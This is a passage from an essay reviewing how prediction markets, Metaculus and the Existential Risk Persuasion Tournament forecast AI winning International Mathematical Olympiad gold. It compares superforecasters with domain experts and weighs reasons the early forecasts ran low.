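Huang and Yang later removed the hints and still reported five solutions, which weakens the creator's main objection. The concern about researchers who already know the answers remains. The offer was a good way to test it, because nobody in July 2025 could tune a strategy to the 2026 problems.

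Traders on Manifold were just as doubtful. The market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* allowed models to attempt the problems after their release, but traders still put the chance at 6% in August.

### The moving date on Metaculus

Metaculus asks many of its forecasters for a date instead of a yes or no. After OpenAI's announcement, an account called JGalt posted the median forecast of the year in which an AI would win IMO gold, as it had stood each July:

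| Forecast made in | Median year |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The post doesn't name the site, but the wording closely matches a Metaculus question that opened in March 2021. The median moved by 14 years between the first two July forecasts, long before AlphaProof. During that period, language models improved much faster than expected on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems with short answers. By July 2024, the median was off by only a year.

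The Metaculus question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), requires an open-source system, so the 2025 golds did not settle it. Its estimate was 21 June 2026 just before the contest and 28 August 2026 some time after the golds. If some forecasters were allowing extra time for an open system, JGalt's table makes the forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

A median date is also hard to interpret for an event that can happen only once a year. In December 2024, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median of November 2025, when there is no Olympiad. If they were considering only the July contests, they thought a gold by summer 2025 was about as likely as a later one. By early July 2025, their median had moved back to 10 January 2026, over the same months that the Manifold prices fell.

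A question about when AI will win gold also needs a rule on whether old exams count. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about a bet between individuals, quotes Metaculus criteria that count only the most recent IMO. The post argues that this rule prevents models from training on the test while still letting them practise on earlier contests, as students do.

### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

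Surveys give a better idea of what people thought before there was news to react to. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

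The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Four of them tracked AI benchmarks: MATH, the Olympiad, MMLU (a multiple-choice test in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
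|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' 8.6% is almost the same as Christiano's 8% from earlier that year, so his forecast was fairly typical of informed opinion. The superforecasters' 2.3% receives a logarithmic penalty of 5.4 bits, nearly two more than his.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had found the same bias a year earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how he set up a contest in mid-2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and underestimated both. They underestimated progress again in his follow-up for 2023. Soon after his first results appeared in June 2022, a trader linked to them on the Manifold page as a reason to expect faster progress at the Olympiad too.

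Reviews disagree about which group did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underpredicted even more than the forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. The reviews may be describing different years, because the 2026 review also reports that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year and the superforecasters hadn't.

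Steinhardt also asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei to forecast AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this in July 2025 when he announced that the OpenAI project he led had reached IMO gold.

### Why were the early forecasts so low?

One explanation is that forecasters had no trend to extrapolate, because no system had earned a meaningful Olympiad score by 2022 and a medal is all or nothing. This matters because, across the tournament's resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. But forecasters also underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, where they had past results to extrapolate. The missing trend might explain why the Olympiad forecast was the lowest of the four, but gold may simply have been the hardest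 target.

Another explanation is that few people had worked on the problem, so a little more money and effort brought quick gains. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that people would offer this excuse, and Christiano had rejected it in advance. This explanation fits the market better than it fits the surveys. In 2025, a trader named Lorenzo stayed out of the market partly because it was unclear whether the leading companies would invest much in this test, and outsiders could easily miss an effort as small and short as OpenAI's. But forecasters in 2022 should have allowed for the chance that someone would start trying within the next three years.

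The third possibility is that nobody could have foreseen the new method. Language models that reason for hours and train on tasks that are hard to verify did not exist in 2022, and they surprised well-informed people even in 2025. In his preview for Epoch AI, Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, with most of that chance depending on an exam with favourable geometry problems. Language models won gold instead, and Burnham said afterwards that he hadn't expected them to improve at proofs so soon.

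The new method enabled language models to reach gold within the time limit, but AI was already close to gold without it. Formal systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, and ByteDance's 30 points in 2025 would have been enough in 2024 or 2026. Even if language models had made no progress on proofs, someone would probably have reached a gold-level score within a year or two, though with more time than the students get.

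The misses on other benchmarks suggest a more general cause. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how fast AI would improve at almost everything these studies measured, and the Olympiad was an extreme case.

### What one medal can show about forecasters

The tournament itself gives reasons to be careful about ranking forecasters by these results and trusting the winners' forecasts about the future of AI.

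The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000, which would make these very poor forecasts. But the outcomes were not independent, because better language models raise several scores at once. If they had overlapped as much as possible, the chance would have been 2.3%, the lowest of the four. The same calculation for the experts gives between 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The experts did better either way, but four related questions provide much less evidence than four independent ones.

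The experts' greater optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may have done better on AI only because experts in each field expected more progress than the superforecasters did.

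Forecasters' accuracy on the questions that resolved by 2025 also had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks from AI.

Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability of this at 1% and the experts put it at 9%, a gap similar to the one in their forecasts for the IMO gold.
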